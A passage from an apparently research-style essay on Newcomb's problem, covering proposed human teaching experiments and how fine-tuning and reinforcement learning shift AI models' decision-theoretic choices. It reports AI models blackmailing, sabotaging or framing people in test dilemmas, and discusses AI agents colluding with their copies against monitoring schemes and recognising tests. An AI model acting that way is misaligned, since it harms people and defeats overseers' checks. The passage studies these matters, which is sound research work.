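Neal instead proposes sorting people into categories and recording how often the people in each category take one box. The predictor then forecasts one-boxing for a fixed share of each category, chosen so that the predictions are equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. In the invented example below, a questionnaire divides the students in each course into two categories of equal size.

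| | No-argument course | Causal course |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers in category A | 70% | 50% |
| One-boxers in category B | 30% | 10% |
| Share of A forecast to take one box | 100% | 84% |
| Share of B forecast to take one box | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy for one-boxers | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy for two-boxers | 70% | 70% |

In the causal course, for instance, one-boxers from category A make up 25% of the group and those from category B make up 5%. The predictor correctly forecasts 84% of the category A one-boxers and none of those in category B, so it is right about 21 of every 30 one-boxers, or 70%. The teaching has moved 20% of people from one box to two, but the predictor is no less accurate for them. Participants in both courses can therefore truthfully be told the same accuracy figure.

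Participants must not know their own category, because those in category B could then work out that the box was empty. The experimenters would also have to test the method on earlier groups, because the accuracy they announce may affect participants' choices. Neal suggests adjusting the announced accuracy until it matches the actual accuracy.

With a 70% predictor, the prizes could be $100 in the opaque box and $20 in the transparent one. One-boxers would then win $70 on average and two-boxers $50. Each theory would favour its own choice by $20, so the stakes would be balanced. Everyone would choose once, in private, and give a verdict afterwards. Half of each course would choose after a month and the other half after six months.

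Within each course, the experimenters should also replace the predictor with Naito and Shirado's random wheel for some participants. If the causal course increased two-boxing as much with the wheel as with the predictor, it would have taught people to read the rules or to stop gambling, and the dominance argument might not have contributed to the increase.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
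| Verdicts differ between the causal and evidential courses, but choices do not | Teaching changed only the answer |
| Choices differ with the predictor but not with the wheel | Teaching changed what people do in Newcomb's problem |
| The causal and no-argument courses produce the same choices | The causal argument added nothing to a clear explanation |
| Choices differ after one month but not after six | The change did not last |

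Conformity could still produce the second result, so participants should also face an unfamiliar problem with the same structure.

If half of the people in the no-argument course take one box, about 170 people per course at each date would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. The total would be 1,020 people and about $60,000 in prizes, not counting the wheel groups. Detecting a fall of seven percentage points, as in meat purchases, would take about 800 people per course at each date.

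The experimenters should also ask each person how likely they thought the predictor was to be right about them. Neal regards private knowledge as the biggest threat to a real Newcomb problem, because someone who has just thought of an unusual argument may feel that no questionnaire could have foreseen it. With prizes of $100 and $20, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box only if the person thinks the predictor is more than 60% likely to be right. A student who took both boxes because she thought the likelihood was 55% would have done what both evidential and causal decision theory recommend, regardless of what her course had taught her.

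## What the human evidence suggests about fine-tuning AI models

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model on selected examples or documents to change how it behaves. Its effects on a model can be compared to the effects of instruction on a person. In both cases, a researcher can ask which choice is rational, then check separately whether choices have changed and whether the change extends to problems the training or instruction didn't cover. The analogy is only about how these results relate to each other, and doesn't assume that a model learns the way a student does.

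The human studies give some reason to think that a model fine-tuned to call two-boxing rational might keep taking one box. In those studies, students' answers changed mostly on the cases their teachers had covered, and people broke rules they had just endorsed.

Newcomb-like problems are also less far-fetched for AI models than for people. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers could have reasons to want either theory. Some safety proposals use several AI agents to police one another and rely on each being willing to betray the rest. Agents that treat their copies' choices as linked to their own might collude instead. But *Kimi likes causal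 decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note on a training experiment, warns that agents that follow causal decision theory may be more prone to turf wars when they work for the same company.

### How models answer without special training

In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. It separates competence questions, which have a correct answer, from attitude questions, which don't, such as whether to take one box. The MIT problem set made the same distinction. The current version of the dataset, DTBench, has 407 competence questions and 130 attitude questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes model scores. Random guessing would score 40% on the competence questions.

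*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post from 2026, summarises the 2024 results as showing that models more likely to one-box also did better on the competence questions and on general tests of ability. This is the opposite of the pattern among people, where the group that knows most about the subject leans towards taking two boxes.

The best models now differ little in competence. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the competence questions correctly. A model with that score can work out what causal decision theory recommends, so if it takes one box, that's probably not because it failed to follow the dominance argument. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were each asked 100 times which decision theory is correct, and both named functional decision theory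 every time.

The LessWrong post gave Newcomb's problem to seven models that were current in early 2026, each from a different company, and all seven took one box. The test was informal and used one main prompt, which asked for the models' "personal" answers, and the post says that word may have influenced them. The seven answers also aren't independent. The post suggests that the models may have absorbed the answer from online writing about decision theory, or that the people who rated their replies during training preferred one-boxing.

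The author also asked whether the answer would change if the million dollars became $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, and the others that replied stayed with one. The post interprets staying as a sign of principle, but that depends on the predictor:

| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990.99 | $1,010.01 |
| 99.95% | About $1,000.50 | About $1,000.50 |
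| 100% | $1,001 | $1,000 |

With a perfect predictor, one-boxing still pays a dollar more, and Claude's reply assumed that case. Grok calculated roughly the figures in the top row, where evidential, causal and functional decision theory all recommend taking two boxes, but it took one. Its answer looks more like a remembered response to a famous puzzle than the result of applying any theory, though a single reply is weak evidence.

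Disguised questions are harder to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card* describes one in which a programmer, Alice, asks an assistant whether her machine-learning program will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the program will train an agent to act more as causal than as evidential decision theory prescribes, and the question is whether it must tell her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. That counts as the causal answer, but the post notes that the question is obviously about other things too. A model might favour evidential decision theory and still see no duty to mention the issue.

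### What different training material could teach

A developer who wants a model to follow a particular decision theory could train it on arguments, on example choices or on the results of its own choices.

| Training material | Nearest human counterpart | Most direct effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents or conversations that argue for a theory | A lecture | Verdicts and reasons | The model repeats the argument and chooses as before |
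| Example choices without reasons | A drill | Choices in similar cases | The model learns the answer to one puzzle |
| Scores for the results of its own choices | Playing for money | Choices | The scoring rule favours a theory nobody meant to teach |

Training on example choices leaves the most uncertainty about which rule a model will learn. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand replies that take both boxes. Those replies fit causal decision theory, but they also fit "take everything on offer" and "never give up a certain gain". The training makes similar replies more likely, but it doesn't determine which rule the model will apply to other problems.

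What a model learns from fine-tuning can depend partly on what it has read beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the models' intended values before giving them ordinary fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The same thousand two-boxing replies might therefore teach causal decision theory to a model that had first read an explanation of it, but only a habit of two-boxing to a model that had not.

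Behaviour in games also needs careful interpretation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested models on standard economic games and found that GPT-4o cooperated excessively and responded little to incentives. They propose fine-tuning to give models chosen preferences. But a model that cooperates whatever the payoffs isn't reasoning evidentially about its opponent, and training it to defect may only make it respond to the payoffs.

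### Training on reasons

The best evidence on teaching a model reasons comes from ethics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could advance its assigned goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved.

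| Fine-tuning material | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good choices in scenarios like the test | 15% |
| Good choices in such scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

Training on about 10,000 demonstrations of the right choice, in scenarios very similar to the test, helped surprisingly little. Training on advice conversations matched the best result with 1/28 of the text, even though the human user faced the dilemma in those conversations and the model only talked about it. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. The last row shows that the advice format alone was not enough. In the final step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's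 statement of how Claude should act, and most of the benefit disappeared without that step.

Giving advice means judging someone else's case, but the test measured what the model itself did. So training on verdicts and reasons changed the model's behaviour, as the class on the ethics of meat changed students' behaviour. Whether this would work for decision theory is less certain, because Claude had already been trained extensively against blackmail and deception, and the added reasons could reinforce that training. A model fine-tuned on the dominance argument has also read many good arguments against it, and its earlier training may not favour two-boxing.

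The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories of AIs behaving well. This cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one test. Documents taught facts better than conversations with the same content. But after this training, the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". If a developer trained a model on documents stating that it accepts causal decision theory, the model might learn this as a fact about a named character and give a different answer when asked for its own view.

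Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Someone who fine-tunes a model on Newcomb's problem should therefore expect a narrow change until tests on other problems show a wider one.

### How a reward can select a theory

Reinforcement learning lets a model try a task many times and makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. With the usual methods, a model whose reward is the money it wins in Newcomb's problem would learn to take both boxes, even though one-boxers get rich.

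Suppose a model takes one box in 90% of its attempts, and the predictor runs a separate copy of it to make each forecast. The copy also takes one box 90% of the time, so the opaque box has a 90% chance of being full in each attempt, whichever choice the model makes.

| How often the model takes one box | Average for one-boxing attempts | Average for two-boxing attempts | Average for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
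| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |

When a training method compares attempts by the same model, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more, so the method reinforces it. As the model two-boxes more often, it moves down the table and its average payoff falls. A method that compared whole models and kept those with the highest average payoffs would favour one-boxing.

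Greene's two imaginary experiments, one varying the act and the other the theory people follow, thus become alternative ways of computing a score. MacDermott and colleagues express the difference in notation. Let U be the payoff, D the act and R the rule that produces the act, and let "do" mean setting something from outside instead of observing it. Leaving aside anything the chooser sees beforehand, the theories maximise:

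- Causal decision theory: E[U | do(D = d)]
- Evidential decision theory: E[U | D = d]
- Functional decision theory: E[U | do(R = r)]

Comparing attempts by one model keeps R fixed and varies D, which is close to the causal calculation. Comparing models with different weights varies R. Unlike the other two theories, functional decision theory also treats every copy of the rule as changing together.

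### An experiment with Kimi

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tests whether training of this kind also changes a model's verdicts. The experiment used Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. Each player in effect decides whether to give up one point so that the other player gains two.

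In one of the 32 scenarios, two stallholders must post their prices at the same moment, and each can either keep the standard price or slash it. Both stallholders are the same model reading the same sheet. None of the scenarios contains words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "Newcomb".

At each step the model made 16 attempts at every scenario, and the researchers scored each attempt by its average payoff against the other attempts in its group. Let c be the share of attempts that cooperate. In a large group, with these payoffs, a cooperator can expect 2c − 1 points and a defector 2c. Defecting always scores one point more, so training reinforces it. But the average score over all attempts is c, which falls to zero as cooperation disappears. After 70 steps, or about 36,000 attempts, training had converged on defection.

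Training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential option to the causal one, and two moved the other way:

| Subject of the question | Moved to the causal answer | Moved to the evidential answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemmas against copies | 3 | 0 |
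| Predictors | 7 | 0 |
| Several parties | 8 | 0 |
| Stag hunts, games where cooperating pays only if others do too | 3 | 0 |
| Abstract questions | 3 | 2 |

The change clearly extended beyond the training scenarios, none of which involved a predictor. It reversed about a third of the answers that had been evidential. Answers to the abstract questions hardly changed on balance, which fits poorly with the large shift in Kimi's favourite theory. This may be partly because the benchmark counted only one answer per question, which can hide a change in probabilities. On one question, the share of causal answers rose from 12% to 25% over about 1,000 samples, but the counted answer was evidential both times.

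Kimi was trained on choices first and its verdicts followed, whereas human courses start with verdicts and may or may not change choices. One commenter on the note had expected Kimi's behaviour to change, but not the theory it endorsed in the abstract. The change in endorsement might not reflect a new theory of choice, though. Another commenter suggests that Kimi may simply associate causal decision theory with any act that people call defection.

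Defecting may even have been consistent with evidential decision theory. Suppose a player thinks its own rate of cooperation is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. It should then think its copy has a two-thirds chance of cooperating if it cooperates itself, and a one-third chance if it defects. Cooperating therefore has an expected value of a third of a point and defecting two-thirds of a point, so an evidential theorist would defect. A player would have an evidential reason to cooperate only if it expected its copy to match its choice more reliably than this.

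Kimi's new verdict also depended on how the researchers asked for it:

| Question | "Yes" before training | "Yes" after training |
|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma? | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Since LessWrong mostly recommends cooperating, someone with a settled view should answer both questions the same way. On the second question, Kimi's written reasoning led it to the forum's answer. A student who accepted a teacher's answer without much conviction might also drop it after hearing that another respected group disagreed.

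The statistics rule out chance as the explanation for the differences between the two versions of Kimi, but the results come from one final training run on one model. An earlier run gave broadly similar results, though the researchers changed the scenarios partway through it. They also made the effect as easy to observe as they could, and think it very unlikely that a company would train on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary training with many agents would probably push models towards causal reasoning more weakly. A company could reverse the push by scoring the agents as a team, since each act of cooperation in Kimi's game takes one point from the player who cooperates and gives two to the other, raising the total by one.

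### Where the analogy with students fails

Experiments on models can avoid the selection effects that make the human surveys so hard to interpret. A researcher can copy a single model and assign each copy different training, so no copy ends up in a course because it already favors the answer, and none drop out along the way. The researcher can also ask one copy for a verdict and have another make the choice, so that stating a view cannot affect the choice.

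Sampling one fine-tuned model a thousand times is more like asking one student the same question a thousand times than testing a thousand students. The samples show precisely how that model chooses, but they provide little evidence about whether the training would work again.

Models' training data also includes the decision theory literature. Near the start of training, Kimi's reasoning on the price-card scenario immediately identified it as a prisoner's dilemma and compared it with Newcomb's problem. The reasoning also included the remark that "many similar LLM prompt engineering puzzles are designed to elicit this cooperation", and Kimi then cooperated. A participant who made that remark would have guessed what the experimenter wanted. A commenter on the note similarly argues that a model's stated preference reflects what it expects its user to want to hear, and that people who bring up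 functional decision theory usually favor it.

A predictor is much easier to build for an AI model than for a human, because the experimenter can run a copy of the model. But models normally choose their words partly at random. If a model takes one box half the time, a separately sampled copy will match it only half the time. If the model can take that rate into account, its choice also gives it no evidence about the forecast. The experimenter can solve both problems by giving both runs the same random numbers in an identical computing set-up, so that their outputs match.

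But a model in that position may be the copy, because one of the two runs is the copy. Neal's argument about simulations then applies, and causal decision theory can recommend taking only one box.

A model has no use for a million dollars, so its answer to the standard Newcomb's problem is at most a prediction about an imagined act. A better test of its disposition would offer a prize that helps with a task it is actually carrying out.

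### An experiment on copies of one model

Researchers could train copies of one model with public weights in seven ways. Two groups of copies would read arguments, one group for taking both boxes and the other for taking only one. Two more groups would see only examples of one choice or the other, without arguments. Another two would play Newcomb's problem for a score, which would be computed by comparing attempts in one group and whole models in the other. The last group would read an explanation of the four outcomes with no argument for either choice.

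Each kind of training should have five separate runs, 35 in all, and the run should be the unit of comparison. If training on arguments for taking both boxes had the same effect as the explanation group's training, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that all five runs trained on those arguments would take both boxes more often than every run in the explanation group.

To measure the model's verdict, researchers would ask fresh copies of the model which choice in Newcomb's problem is rational and which decision theory is correct. They should ask both what the model itself thinks and what a model with its name thinks, with and without mentioning philosophers or LessWrong.

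**Choice.** Other copies of the model would work on a long data-processing job that needs computing time. A scheduler openly offers the model 20 extra processor-hours, along with a sealed allocation of either 100 hours or none. Before the model chooses, the scheduler fills the sealed allocation if it predicts that the model will leave the 20 hours. If the scheduler's predictions are right 70% of the time, evidential decision theory favours leaving the 20 hours and causal decision theory favours taking them, each by a margin of 20 hours.

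The first predictor could run a matched copy of the model and reverse 30% of its forecasts at random, which would make it exactly 70% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers. But if the model is the copy, leaving the 20 hours raises the real run's expected allocation by 40 hours. A causal theorist who cares about the real run's job would therefore leave the 20 hours if it thought the probability of being the copy was above one-third. The experiment also needs a second predictor that never runs the model on this task and forecasts from its answers to unrelated questions, though this predictor would be harder to make accurate. If a model left the 20 hours with the first predictor but took everything with the second, and explained why, it would be applying causal reasoning that the lesson about boxes did not contain.

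**Transfer.** Small changes to the scheduler would separate a theory from a habit:

| When the allocation is filled | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Habit of taking both | Habit of taking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice, by prediction | Both | One | Both | One |
| After the choice, in response to it | One | One | Both | One |
| By a coin toss | Both | Both | Both | One |

A model that had learned causal decision theory would give up the 20 hours if doing so caused the larger allocation to arrive, while a model that had learned only to take both would keep them. The coin toss tests for the same difference with evidential decision theory. Researchers should use several disguised versions of Newcomb's problem, because a model could learn the answer to the scheduler version as easily as the answer to the version with boxes.

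Researchers could check for recognition by asking separate copies of the model what puzzle each version of the task resembles, then comparing the model's choices in versions the copies recognise as Newcomb's problem with its choices in the others. Searching the model's reasoning for the word "Newcomb" would be a weaker check, because a model could recognise the test without mentioning it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

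The researchers should repeat all the measures after further ordinary training, as a human study would retest students after six months. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement from their documents survived later reinforcement learning. The effect of teaching a model to one-box might not last if the later training scored copies of the model against one another, as Kimi's did.
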